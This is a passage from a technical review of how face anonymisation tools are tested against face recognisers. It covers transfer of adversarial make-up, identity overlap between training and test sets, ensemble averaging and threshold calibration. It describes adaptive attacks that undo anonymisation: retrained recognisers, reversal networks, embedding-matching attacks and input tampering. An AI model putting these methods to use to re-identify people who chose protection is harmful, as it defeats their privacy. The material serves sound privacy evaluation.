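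### Why DiffAM's make-up carried over poorly

DiffAM copies the make-up in a reference picture onto a photograph and adjusts it so that recognisers identify the wearer as somebody else. In *DiffAM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained against three of four recognisers (FaceNet, MobileFace, IR152 and IRSE50) and tested on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. At an FMR of 0.01, the make-up fooled the left-out recogniser 77.9 per cent of the time on average. But in *How Private is Private?*, DiffAM hid 0.1 per cent of faces at the same FMR.

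The explanation given there is that make-up trained against those four networks transfers imperfectly to modern recognisers. Training finds and makes the small changes to the picture that move a network's embedding furthest in the wanted direction. These changes depend on the network's weights, so a network with other weights may respond to different details, and the same make-up then hardly moves its embedding. Training against three networks at once favours changes that work on all three, but these may still exploit something the three have in common.

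Another reason for the gap is that Sun and colleagues count a success when the altered face matches a chosen target person, whereas the later test counts one when the face stops matching its original. An altered face can match the target and still match the original. For example, if the embeddings of the original and the target are at right angles, an altered face can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original and 0.3 with the target, because the squares of the two cosines sum to 0.45 and can sum to as much as 1. At a threshold of 0.25, the recogniser accepts the altered face as both people.

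The later comparison used none of the four older networks, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap each reason explains. Together, the reasons were enough to reverse a ranking. DiffAM and AMT-GAN beat TIP-IM and TI-DIM in the 2024 test, but in 2026 TIP-IM and TI-DIM hid more than 90 per cent of faces at an FMR of 0.001, while DiffAM and AMT-GAN hid almost none.

On one set of celebrity photographs in the 2024 results, PGD noise made against the other three networks raised the share of faces that matched the target from 12.7 to 44.0 per cent for MobileFace and from 7.3 to 36.9 per cent for IRSE50, but only from 1.1 to 1.9 per cent for FaceNet. An old network can be the hardest to fool if it differs enough from the networks the noise was designed for.

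### Telling strength from kinship

If a newer recogniser accepts more altered faces than an older one, it may be better at recognising faces, or it may just be unrelated to the network that the anonymiser attacked. To help separate these explanations, we can use data from *FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), which reimplemented 17 anonymisers and tested them on LFW. The noise methods computed their patterns against ArcFace. The table gives the TAR at an FMR of 0.001.

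| Treatment | ArcFace | CosFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| MI-FGSM noise | 0.801 | 0.942 | 0.965 |
| TIP-IM noise | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Heavy blur | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.848 |
| G²Face | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.757 |
| CIAGAN | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.077 |
| k-Same, $k=5$ | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.029 |

MI-FGSM noise lowers ArcFace's true acceptance rate by 18 percentage points and AdaFace's by only 2. AdaFace does worse than ArcFace on blurred faces and on G²Face's output, so it is not simply the stronger network. Most of its advantage against the noise seems to come from the noise having been made to fool ArcFace. A test on ArcFace alone would therefore have overstated how well MI-FGSM protects privacy.

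CIAGAN and k-Same, which replace the whole face, score about the same on all three networks. However, CIAGAN's TAR here is 0.064 to 0.077, higher than the 0.034 and 0.019 that Maximov and colleagues measured with their two older FaceNets on the same collection and at the same FMR. Part of the difference may come from the reimplementation, but newer networks seem to recognise about two to four times as many of its faces. This is a real loss of protection, though much smaller than DiffAM's.

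This does not show in the results on unaltered photographs. All three newer networks accept about 98.4 per cent of LFW's mated pairs, almost exactly what Sandberg reports for FaceNet. LFW is too easy to separate good recognisers, so a high TAR on it shows that a network is working properly, but not that it is among the strongest. On the harder test on Idiap's results page, FaceNet identified 93 per cent of people at a false alarm rate of 0.001, while the other networks with results identified between 13 and 80 per cent. FaceNet was strong for its generation, but ArcFace is not among the networks listed there.

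In the toolbox, TI-DIM and TIP-IM have TARs between 0.79 and 0.94 on LFW, but seven months later *How Private is Private?* gives 0.065 and 0.070 on UTILFACE. The toolbox limits the noise to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. In the later study, observers rated the visible defects in TI-DIM's pictures at 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 2.1 for the originals, so TI-DIM's noise was probably much stronger there. Two of the three successes in the October comparison may therefore be due in large part to heavy damage to the pictures.

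### Circular tests

A recogniser is least independent when the anonymiser it tests was trained against it. Training can continue until that recogniser no longer matches the altered face to the original, and the test will then give a TAR at or below chance, even if every other recogniser still matches the two. Testers avoid this obvious mistake, but partial dependence is common because public recognisers share training photographs, architectures and losses.

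Gafni and colleagues tested their software with two FaceNets, one of which was trained on the same dataset, VGGFace2, as the recogniser built into the software. That recogniser, a ResNet-50, supplies the generator with a description of the person.

If the overlap in training data had made the test easier, the FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace should have recognised more of the altered faces. It accepted 0.035 of them, against 0.038 for the VGGFace2 version. Since it also does slightly worse on unaltered pairs, a fairer comparison divides each network's rate by its rate on unaltered pairs, which gives 3.6 per cent against 3.9. The overlap therefore did not visibly help the anonymiser. But the two FaceNets share an architecture, so this comparison can't rule out a weakness common to both.

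The gallery search used ArcFace, which is less closely related to the built-in recogniser, but the search produced ranks, which can't be compared with a TAR of 0.038. Measuring ArcFace's TAR on the same altered LFW pairs would have answered the question directly.

### People the recognisers already knew

A recogniser may also have learned from photographs of the people in the test. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found many of the people in the LFW test set, and some of the same images, in MS1MV2, a common training set. They trained recognisers on equal-sized subsets of MS1MV2 with and without these people. Including them raised measured accuracy, and raised it more on harder test sets.

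UTILFACE is more likely than LFW to overlap with the recognisers' training data, because its images come from training sets. In the ensemble, the CosFace network was trained on Glint360K and the AdaFace network on MS1MV2, both of which supplied test images. ArcFace was trained on MS1MV3, another version of the celebrity collection behind MS1MV2. The selection also favoured people with many varied pictures, and Glint360K and MS1MV2 have far more pictures per person than the other two sources. The recognisers had therefore probably seen a large share of the 2,069 test people in training. The researchers do not report removing these people, although they avoided one heart-rate dataset because their pulse-reading models had been trained on it.

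The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026). They tested a recogniser trained on WebFace42M with people from MS1MV3, then removed the 88.6 per cent of those people who also seemed to be in WebFace42M, keeping the recogniser the same.

| FMR | Mated pairs missed, all people | Mated pairs missed, after removal |
|---|---|---|
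| 0.0001 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| 0.00001 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 0.000001 | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The increase has two causes. Two photographs of an unfamiliar person are harder to match at any threshold, which by itself multiplies the misses by about 3.4. The recogniser also gives a few pairs of unfamiliar strangers very high similarities, which forces a stricter threshold. This second cause matters only at very low false match rates. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the cosine threshold was 0.149 for familiar people and 0.150 for unfamiliar ones.

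For UTILFACE, this suggests that the thresholds at FMRs of 0.01 and 0.001 are sound, and that the one at 0.0001 may be slightly too loose. For mated pairs, the TARs in the October comparison are probably somewhat too high for people the recognisers have never seen. On ordinary photographs the difference is about one percentage point at an FMR of 0.0001, far too small to make up for the poor results of DiffAM or Adv-Makeup.

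The effect of overlap could be larger for Chameleon or CIAGAN, because many of their altered faces may lie near the threshold, where a small shift in similarity changes the decision. Dai and colleagues measured the effect only on unaltered photographs, using three recognisers that were all trained on WebFace photographs, so we can't tell from their figures whether it is larger.

Overlap makes the test more conservative, because an anonymiser looks worse than it would for a private individual. But a recogniser can still work well on people it wasn't trained on. An ArcFace network trained on MS1MV3, apparently the one in the October ensemble, accepted 93 per cent of mated pairs at an FMR of 0.0001 when Dai and colleagues tested it on 150,000 people they had screened out of its training data.

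### What an ensemble can fix

A natural reply to all this is to use several recognisers and combine them, as the October comparison does. Averaging does reduce errors peculiar to one network. Suppose each of $M$ recognisers makes errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging three recognisers whose errors are independent ($\rho=0$) removes two thirds of the error variance. If the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.8, averaging removes only 13 per cent, and adding more recognisers of the same sort cannot bring the total reduction above 20 per cent.

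ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace are unlikely to be independent. All three are residual networks trained as classifiers with a margin, and their training sets overlap heavily, since Glint360K is an extension of MS1MV2. They ranked the twelve anonymisers in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.965 and 1. They could agree this closely because the ranking is right or because they share the same weaknesses. Testing with a recogniser of a different design, trained on other people, could show which explanation is correct.

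Averaging can also miss a leak in a privacy test, because an attacker needs only one recogniser that works. If ArcFace gives an altered face a cosine of −0.10 with the original, while CosFace and AdaFace each give 0.40, the average is 0.233. This is just under the ensemble's threshold of 0.247, so the test counts the face as hidden. But 0.40 is above every individual threshold the researchers used, so an attacker using either CosFace or AdaFace would have found the match.

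At an FMR of 0.001, TIP-IM's TAR is 0.030 with ArcFace, 0.132 with AdaFace and 0.070 with the ensemble. An attacker using AdaFace alone would therefore match nearly twice as many faces as the ensemble. For measuring privacy, the highest TAR among the recognisers, each at its own threshold, is more useful than the ensemble's TAR.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is to train the same anonymiser several times, each time against a different recogniser, and score every version with every recogniser. If the TAR is low only when the training and testing networks are the same or related, the anonymiser has learned to fool a particular network. If the TAR stays low for every pairing, the anonymiser has removed something that recognisers in general rely on. The recognisers should include FaceNet, so that the new results can be compared with the old ones, and at least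 one network that was not public when the anonymiser was finished.

No recogniser on the panel should have been trained on the people in the test. Dai and colleagues describe how to check this with a separate recogniser trained on neither the test collection nor the training set. They use it to find each test person's best match in the training set. They then do the same for people known to be absent, which shows how high the best match among two million strangers scores by chance. A test person who scores above the 99.9th percentile of those chance matches counts as present. In a hand check of 100 people flagged this way in another benchmark, about 69 per cent of the judgeable cases were confirmed. The method therefore discards some people unnecessarily, but this matters little when plenty remain.

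Removing everyone who seemed to be in MS1MV3 from WebFace42M still left 1.97 million people to test on, though the official site no longer offers WebFace42M. A smaller check needs no new pictures. The researchers in the October study could drop the people their three recognisers had trained on and recompute the true acceptance rates from the altered images they already have. If CIAGAN's rate of 0.041 hardly changes, the overlap between training and test identities can be ignored for that comparison.

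Even the full experiment would test only recognisers trained on ordinary faces. An attacker who retrains one on altered faces could recognise people more accurately than any network on the panel.

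## Does the attacker know how the faces were altered?

An unaware attacker treats an altered face as an ordinary photograph and runs a standard recogniser on it. An adaptive attacker knows that software has altered the face and adjusts the attack. Gafni and colleagues' true acceptance rate (TAR) of 0.038, CIAGAN's 0.034 and every figure in the 2026 retest of twelve anonymisers come from tests that assume an unaware attacker. These figures would be higher with an adaptive attacker. The size of the increase depends on the software, and for some kinds it is very large.

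### Altering the comparison photographs too

Suppose some software hides faces by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs, a crude kind of blur. The table gives the brightness of one row of four pixels in a photograph of Anna and in one of Ben.

| | Sharp photograph | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 50, 90, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Ben | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 35, 60 |

Somebody now publishes a different photograph of Anna, which the software has reduced to two pixels (31, 69). An unaware attacker stretches this back to four pixels (31, 31, 69, 69) and compares it with the sharp gallery photographs. The sum of squared differences is 1,604 for Anna and 244 for Ben, so the attacker names Ben. An adaptive attacker first applies the same averaging to both gallery photographs. The sums are then 2 for Anna and 97 for Ben, so the attacker names Anna. The averaging left the difference between the two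 faces largely intact, but it made Anna's picture look unlike any sharp photograph of her.

Newton and colleagues called the second approach parrot recognition and the ordinary test naive recognition. They recognised far more faces with parrot recognition, which can identify up to 100 per cent of people whose faces have been pixelated or masked. k-Same's $1/k$ bound still holds against this attack, because its proof requires no assumptions about the recogniser.

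Few researchers have tested privacy methods against an attacker who knows how the data was altered. *A False Sense of Privacy* surveys 49 papers on hiding identity in faces, voices, gait and other traits. Only 8 trained the recogniser on altered data, and only one considered whether an attacker could reverse the alteration, though only in theory.

### Training the recogniser on altered faces

An attacker who alters just the gallery still uses a recogniser trained only on ordinary photographs. The experiments in *A False Sense of Privacy* also retrained the recogniser. They used 1,000 people from CelebA, with 8 to 20 photographs each, and treated a quarter of each person's photographs as the unknown faces. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

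The researchers tested ten anonymisers. The simplest were a black bar over the eyes and a blur. k-RTIO lays a half-transparent picture over the face, and Fawkes makes changes that people can barely see. DP Pix, DP Snow and DP Samp add noise or discard detail in ways proven to satisfy differential privacy. The other three were k-Same-Pixel, CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy, which cuts out the face and paints in a new one. For each anonymiser, the researchers trained an ArcFace network on altered photographs of 9,000 other people.

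When the gallery was altered but the recognisers were trained on ordinary faces, every anonymiser except Fawkes kept identification below 30 per cent. Against the retrained ArcFace, only CIAGAN, DP Samp and k-Same-Pixel did, and identification exceeded 60 per cent for blur, DP Snow and Fawkes. The attacker doesn't need many altered pictures, because networks trained on a mixture with only a quarter of the pictures altered often did as well as those trained on altered pictures alone.

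These figures can't be used to rank the anonymisers, because the researchers chose settings at which recognition started low so that any gain from adapting would show.

CIAGAN was the only case in which the naive test did best and retraining made the recogniser worse. The researchers suspect that CIAGAN's replacement faces leave the network with no useful features to learn. One would expect this if little of the original identity survives, but a training run that went badly would give the same result.

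*A False Sense of Privacy* also gives a rule for choosing whom to test. The tester alters everyone's photographs, runs a recogniser on them and keeps the people the recogniser identifies most often. For groups of 15 to 500 people, this raised identification by more than 10 per cent over the best of ten random draws. For k-Same-Pixel, identification was about 90 per cent with three people chosen this way, about 60 per cent with three chosen at random and 33 per cent for guessing.

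The rule picks people after the attack has shown whom it works on, so the result describes the most exposed people and is weak evidence about a typical user. When the groups are very small, some people will also be picked because the attack happened to work on them by chance. The 90 per cent doesn't contradict k-Same's proof, because the researchers used several photographs per person and averaged them with faces from a separate collection, and the guarantee doesn't hold under those conditions.

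### Undoing the alteration first

Recognisers were not designed for altered pictures, so Todt and colleagues split the attack into two steps. A first network turns the altered picture back into something like the original, and ordinary recognisers then compare the result with an unaltered gallery. They trained this reversal network on original and altered photographs of 4,500 people from CelebA and tested it on 300 others, using fifteen anonymisers and four recognisers. Averaged over the fifteen anonymisers and three of the recognisers, the identification rate was 49.2 per cent with an unaltered gallery, compared with 27.1 per cent with an altered one.

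A reversal network can work by inversion or reconstruction. Inversion undoes the operation itself, for example by putting the squares of the fixed shuffle back in place, and it can do so without any loss. Reconstruction fills in what the alteration destroyed, using what is generally true of faces, such as that both eyes are usually the same colour. Reconstruction always leaves some errors, because part of the result is a guess based on other people's faces.

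Todt and colleagues attacked faces whose squares had been shuffled, using a network with a layer in which any part of the output can depend on any part of the input. Most image networks compute each part of the output from a small neighbourhood of the input, which doesn't help when the missing square is on the other side of the picture. With the added layer, identification of shuffled faces came close to the level for unaltered ones. Without it the attack failed, as did Pix2Pix, a general image-to-image network that earlier researchers had used to reverse anonymisation. A tester who used only Pix2Pix would have wrongly concluded that shuffling protects identity.

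DP Snow, one of the eleven anonymisers that proved at least partly reversible, turns half the pixels grey. After the network restored the pictures, identification worked almost as well as on clean photographs. DP Snow's privacy proof is valid, but it treats two pictures as neighbours if they differ in a single pixel. It therefore limits what anyone can learn about one pixel, and a face covers thousands. The guarantee in the form given earlier, which compares photographs of two different people, would rule this attack out.

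The four methods that resisted reversal were k-Same-Pixel, CIAGAN, DeepPrivacy and k-Same-Eigen, a version of k-Same that averages compressed descriptions of the faces. After reversal, identification did not exceed 15 per cent for any of them. For all but k-Same-Pixel, parrot recognition did better than the reversal network, and even naive recognition came close. Todt and colleagues conclude that a recogniser does better with a missing detail than with a wrongly invented one.

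However, software that counts as irreversible can still reveal identity. Reversibility is measured as the improvement over naive recognition, so software that leaks the same amount to every attacker counts as irreversible. In a gallery of 300, where chance is 0.33 per cent, a recognition rate of 15 per cent would be 45 times chance. The reversal network was also deliberately simple, trained to make pictures look alike without any term for identity, so a better one might recover more from all fifteen.

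### Generators that see the real face

CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy remove the face before they generate a new one. Many newer anonymisers work like face-swapping software, taking the real picture as input and changing the identity. *FIVA* (Rosberg, Aksoy and colleagues, 2023) presents one such anonymiser, with a generator adapted from Gafni and colleagues' network. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001, it gave no true positives on a standard collection of videos, which is the best possible result on the usual test.

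They then collected originals and outputs and trained a reversal network on them, without looking inside the generator. After reversal, face recognition succeeded again. They explain this by a trace that the generator leaves in the picture, which the reversal network can use to infer the changes. The network left ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so an attacker can find out whether a picture has been altered, without being told, by comparing its embeddings before and after reversal.

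Adding a little noise to the published picture made the reversal fail, but this defence may be weaker than it looks. If the software adds noise to everything it publishes, an attacker can collect the noisy outputs and train on them.

*FIVA* also confirms that a TAR below chance can reveal a person's identity. If an anonymiser moves a face's embedding as far as possible from the original, an attacker can flip the sign of every number in the new embedding and search for faces that match the result. FIVA therefore chooses invented identities that are far from both the real embedding and its opposite.

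These results suggest that Gafni and colleagues' software and CIAGAN may not protect faces equally well against adaptive attackers, even though their scores on LFW are nearly equal. CIAGAN held up against such attackers in *A False Sense of Privacy* and in experiments by Todt and colleagues, all of whom also co-wrote *A False Sense of Privacy*. Gafni and colleagues' software passes the real frame through a network much like FIVA's, so its changes may well be reversible, though no one seems to have tried to reverse them.

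Some software alters faces reversibly so that an authorised person can recover the original. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) tests such a method on LFW at an FMR of 0.001. The altered faces had TARs of 0.28 per cent with a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace, 0.56 per cent with ArcFace and 0.49 per cent with AdaFace, three to six times the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Yet the same software can recover a face good enough to re-identify the person. A TAR close to chance therefore doesn't show that the identity is unrecoverable, and the protection depends on who can run the recovery.

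The same comparison gives G²Face TARs of 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, but FDeID-Toolbox measured 76 to 88 per cent on the same collection at the same FMR. The two tests must have run G²Face very differently.

### Reading the identity without restoring the picture

An attacker who only wants a name does not need to restore the photograph. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the same pre-trained ArcFace network. One copy stays fixed and processes original photographs. They train the other to match the fixed copy's embeddings when given altered versions. They use two photographs of each person and train on all four pairings of an original with an altered version, which pushes the network to encode the person's identity rather than pose and lighting.

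The attack targeted four tools for people who want friends, but not face search engines, to recognise them online. TIP-IM and Protego add patterns to the pixels, PerceptFace generates a face that still looks familiar, and WDP uses a diffusion model. The attacker trained on 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people. The test was to find 192 other people in a gallery of 107,676 images. The table shows how often the right person came first in the results.

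| Tool | Ordinary recogniser, one of the two photographs altered | Ordinary recogniser, both altered | Retrained recogniser, one altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 25.5% | 89.6% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 2.6% | 88.0% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 91.7% | 82.3% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 68.2% | 48.4% |

All four tools appear to give excellent protection in the usual test, reported in the first column. The third column shows that an attacker with a modest training set can undo most of that protection.

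The attack in the second column needs no training. If PerceptFace has altered two photographs of the same person, an ordinary recogniser links them nine times out of ten. Guo and colleagues compare the effect to a fixed pseudonym, because the tool moves a person's face to roughly the same new place each time. The link alone doesn't reveal a name, but a single altered photograph with a name beside it would identify the person in all the others.

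Guo and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard to avoid. If friends can still recognise the face, the picture must contain enough information to identify it, and a network can learn to use that information. They don't claim it is impossible to keep a face recognisable to friends but not to a network. The argument doesn't apply to CIAGAN or DeepPrivacy, which aim to make the face unfamiliar to everyone and which Guo and colleagues did not test.

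### What a failed attack proves

The same researchers attacked a related kind of system, which lets a server such as a bank's check a customer's face without receiving a viewable picture. These systems are not anonymisers, because the server must still be able to identify the customer. But their makers also use reversal networks to show that nobody can recover the face.

For two of the systems, MinusFace and PartialFace, the original papers had reported that attempts to recover the faces failed. When Guo and colleagues trained the attacker's network by the original method, Face++, a commercial recogniser, accepted none of the faces recovered from MinusFace and 0.8 per cent of those from PartialFace. After they changed the procedure that adjusts the network's weights and added a standard normalisation step, Face++ accepted 99.8 per cent for MinusFace and 100 per cent for PartialFace. The systems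 had seemed secure because the attacker's network was badly trained.

A third system, DecoyFace, hides another person's face in the image for a reversal network to recover. The better-trained network recovered this decoy instead of the original, and Face++ accepted 1.4 per cent of its output as the original person. The attack that learns embeddings did much better. Guo and colleagues fed the recovered embeddings to Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates a face from an embedding, and Face++ accepted 81.0 per cent of the generated faces as the original person.

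That figure is somewhat generous, because it compares each drawing with the same photograph that DecoyFace had protected. When the drawings were compared with a different photograph of the same person, Amazon's recogniser accepted 41.9 per cent of them, against 92.6 per cent for drawings made from unprotected photographs. The DecoyFace results also come from a reimplementation, since its code was not public.

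*Local Features Meet Stochastic Anonymization* (2024) reports that its system, which alters each picture randomly, resists a reversal network trained on 1.3 million faces, which produced only an average face. The DecoyFace result makes this weak evidence, because a network trained to match pixels will output an average when many originals are possible. Another kind of attack may still recover the identity that the system keeps for recognition. The claim is plausible because randomness removes the fixed pattern on which inversion depends, but it needs a test with a network that learns embeddings.

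### Do these attackers have too much access?

Defenders of the standard test can answer that an ordinary stalker has neither thousands of matching pairs nor the skill to use them. The attacks differ considerably in what they require.

| Attack | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|
| Parrot recognition (Newton and colleagues) | A way to alter the gallery photographs as the software would |
| Retrained ArcFace (*A False Sense of Privacy*) | Altered photographs of about 9,000 other people, labelled by person |
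| Reversal network (Todt and colleagues) | Original and altered photographs of 4,500 other people |
| Embedding attack (Guo and colleagues) | Original and altered photographs of 1,024 other people, two each |

The attacker does not need to understand the software or have an unaltered copy of the target photograph. Anyone who can run the software can make all the pairs of original and altered faces from a public photo collection. The photographs do not have to show real people. For most anonymisers, a reversal network trained on the computer-rendered faces of DigiFace-1M also worked on the real photographs in CelebA.

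The question is mostly whether the attacker can run the software. The code for CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy is public, and tools that people use to protect their own pictures have to be publicly available. A website that alters bystanders' faces will also alter faces in pictures the attacker uploads. In these cases, it seems realistic to assume that the attacker can do this. Limits on uploads would help only if they were tight, because the embedding attack needed just 2,048 pictures.

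The objection is a serious one when a newspaper or hospital alters pictures with its own software and publishes only the results. An attacker might still recognise the type of alteration by eye and imitate it. Todt and colleagues tested this by training reversal networks on the wrong alteration and trying them on blurred faces. Identification fell only gradually when the training blur was slightly stronger or weaker, but it fell sharply when the networks were trained on noise or pixelation instead. Knowing the type of alteration may therefore be enough for a blur, because an attacker can estimate its strength, but it would help much less with a neural generator trained in-house.

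Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* that partial knowledge can still help an attacker. They tested a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tampers slightly with a photograph before FIVA alters it, so that FIVA extracts the wrong identity and leaves the true one in the altered face. The tampering has to be designed against a recogniser, and FIVA contains an ArcFace model. The table gives the share of altered faces still recognised at an FMR of 0.001, averaged over six recognisers.

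| Recogniser the attacker aimed at | Faces recognised |
|---|---|
| None (no tampering) | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% |
| CosFace | 8.5% |
| ArcFace, the one inside FIVA | 20.1% |

An attacker who guessed the right family of recogniser did almost half as well as one who knew the exact recogniser. FaceNet, which the researchers chose because it measures distance differently, was about as useful as a network never trained on faces (1.8 per cent). The threat is narrow because few attackers get to handle a photograph before the software does. Smoothing the input with a simple filter also weakened the attack.

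Only one person needs the skill to train a reversal network for a popular tool. Once that person shares the file, others can run it as easily as they run FaceNet. Attackers can also gain access to the tool later, for example if a company releases its code after the altered pictures have been online for years.

### A test that would settle it

For a given anonymiser, the dispute over access matters only if an attacker who adapts to the anonymiser does much better than one who is unaware of it, and a tester can measure that difference. The studies of CIAGAN come close to doing so, but they report how often the right person came first in a gallery, which can't be compared with a true acceptance rate of 0.034.

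1. The tester alters photographs of a few thousand people for training, and of different people for the test.
2. Four attacks run on the same test pairs: an ordinary recogniser with the gallery unaltered, the same recogniser with the gallery altered, a recogniser retrained on altered faces, and a reversal network followed by an ordinary recogniser.
3. Each attack gets its own threshold at an FMR of 0.001, from non-mated pairs that went through the same steps. The result is the highest of the four TARs.
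4. The tester runs every attack on a method that is known to be reversible, such as the fixed shuffle of squares. An attack that fails there is broken, and its failure elsewhere counts for nothing.
5. The tester repeats the training with 32, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 people and plots the TAR against that number.

Suppose the unaware attacker gets a TAR of 0.04, the best adaptive attacker gets 0.05, and the curve is flat from 300 people upwards. Then the attacker's knowledge makes little difference, and the standard test gives a fair figure for this software. If the adaptive TAR is 0.60, the standard figure holds only while nobody outside can run the software, and its makers should say so when they report the figure. If the curve is still rising at 3,000 people, even the adaptive figure is too low, and the tester needs more pairs before drawing any conclusion.

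## Do the threshold and the image pairs fit the faces under test?

A threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001 has that rate on the pairs the tester used to set it. On other faces, it may accept two in a hundred pairs of strangers, or almost none. The true acceptance rate (TAR) also depends on which photograph of the person the tester compares with the altered one, and on how the tester scores faces that a detector fails to find.

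### What a shift in the strangers' scores does

Suppose that the cosine similarities of non-mated pairs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The FMR at a threshold $t$ is the part of the curve that lies above it:

$$\mathrm{FMR}(t) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If similarity scores between ordinary photographs of different people are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, a threshold of 0.247 is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean and gives a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001. At the same threshold, the tester measures a true acceptance rate (TAR) of 0.038 on altered faces. The table shows how to interpret that TAR if altered faces have a different distribution of similarity scores against strangers' faces.

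| Altered faces against strangers | Real FMR | TAR divided by FMR | An even chance rises, after a match, to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, deviation 0.08 (as before) | 0.001 | 38 | 97% |
| Mean 0.08, deviation 0.08 | 0.018 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Mean 0, deviation 0.10 | 0.007 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Mean −0.08, deviation 0.08 | 0.00002 | about 1,700 | 99.9% |

A paper could report "a TAR of 0.038 at an FMR of 0.001" in all four cases. In the second row, the recogniser accepts the right person only twice as often as it accepts a stranger, so the software hides people well. In the last row, a match almost proves who the person is.

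An attacker who leaves a product at its factory threshold uses that threshold even if it doesn't suit the faces under test. The TAR at that threshold is then a fair measure of the share of genuine pairs this attacker will match, and the actual false match rate (FMR) on those faces determines how far to trust a match.

The same shift raises the FMR by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. Moving the mean up by one standard deviation multiplies an FMR of 0.001 by 18 and an FMR of 0.00001 by about 55, because the tail of the bell curve shrinks by a larger factor with each standard deviation from the mean.

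### Thresholds carried from one collection to another

The European Union's new Entry/Exit System compares travellers' faces with stored photographs. Its rules set error targets for the central system but do not specify how member states should choose thresholds for their own checks. Real passport photographs are hard to obtain for calibration, so *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) tries generated faces. It uses a small recogniser, EdgeFace, and 100 million non-mated pairs from each of two generated collections, FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE. The table shows the results of setting thresholds on FLUXSyn-ID and applying them to Syn-Multi-PIE.

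| Intended FMR | Observed FMR | Observed divided by intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0239 | 24 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0156 | 31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0057 | 57 |
| 0.00005 | 0.0037 | 74 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0013 | 132 |

In the other direction the thresholds were far too strict, and an intended FMR of 0.001 became 0.000006. Much of this gap arises because the generated strangers resemble one another more than real strangers do. Two different people have an average cosine similarity of 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE and 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID, against 0.015 in the two collections of real photographs that Apila tested.

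Thresholds from generated faces were therefore much too strict for real ones. This did little harm on posed portraits, because the mated pairs scored so high that nearly all still passed. On CFPW, a collection with varied lighting and expressions, the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold for an FMR of 0.001 rejected 28.5 per cent of the mated pairs, and the one for 0.00001 rejected 67.6 per cent. An anonymiser tested on CFPW with such a threshold would get credit for hiding people whom the recogniser already fails to match in unaltered photographs.

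Apila's test with morphs comes closest to a privacy test. A morph blends the faces of two people, so like a badly anonymised face it keeps part of a real identity. Apila compared each of 2,175 morphs with both people in it. On the same pictures and at the same intended FMR of 0.001, EdgeFace matched 73.4 per cent of the morphs to the less similar of the two people with the FLUXSyn-ID threshold, and 13.6 per cent with the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold. Apila tested only one recogniser, so the size of this gap may not carry over to others.

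Privacy researchers more often take their thresholds from LFW. Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, checked whether LFW thresholds hold on DigiFace-1M, the collection of computer-rendered faces. Razeghi set a threshold for each of three recognisers at a false match rate of 0.001 on 124,500 LFW pairs of different people, then applied it to 250 rendered people.

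| Recogniser | Threshold from LFW | FMR on DigiFace at that threshold | Threshold set on DigiFace itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFace | 0.351 | 0.073 | 0.523 |
| ADMIS | 0.350 | 0.026 | 0.496 |
| TFace | 0.237 | 0.091 | 0.399 |

The actual rate was 26 to 91 times the intended rate. Razeghi doesn't claim that the 250 people represent the whole collection, but sampling chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in all three recognisers.

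Both studies measured pairs of two artificial faces. A leakage test on a generative model pairs a generated face with a real one, so neither study gives the FMR for that test. Tinsley and colleagues did count mixed pairs, and found them 6.6 times as likely to match as pairs of real people at the same threshold. For anonymised faces, Razeghi's result is most relevant to an attacker who alters the gallery as well. That attacker compares two faces produced by the same software, and if the software makes people look more alike, a threshold set on ordinary photographs will accept far too many pairs of different people.

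### Image quality

The two photographs in an LFW pair are usually similar in quality. Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll (2021), in *Cross-Quality LFW*, scored every LFW photograph for quality from 0 to 1 and found an average gap of only 0.056 within a pair. The gap between an anonymised face and a gallery photograph is usually larger, because anonymisation software often leaves the new face less sharp than the original. Knoche and colleagues also built a harder set of 6,000 pairs from the same collection by blurring and shrinking some photographs and choosing pairs with a large quality gap, 0.327 on average.

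| Recogniser | LFW | Large gaps among the untouched photographs | Large gaps after blurring and shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 99.13% | 74.22% |
| MagFace | 99.63% | 99.35% | 76.95% |
| FaceTransformer | 99.70% | 99.35% | 87.90% |
| ST-M1, trained on mixed resolutions | 97.30% | 96.50% | 90.97% |

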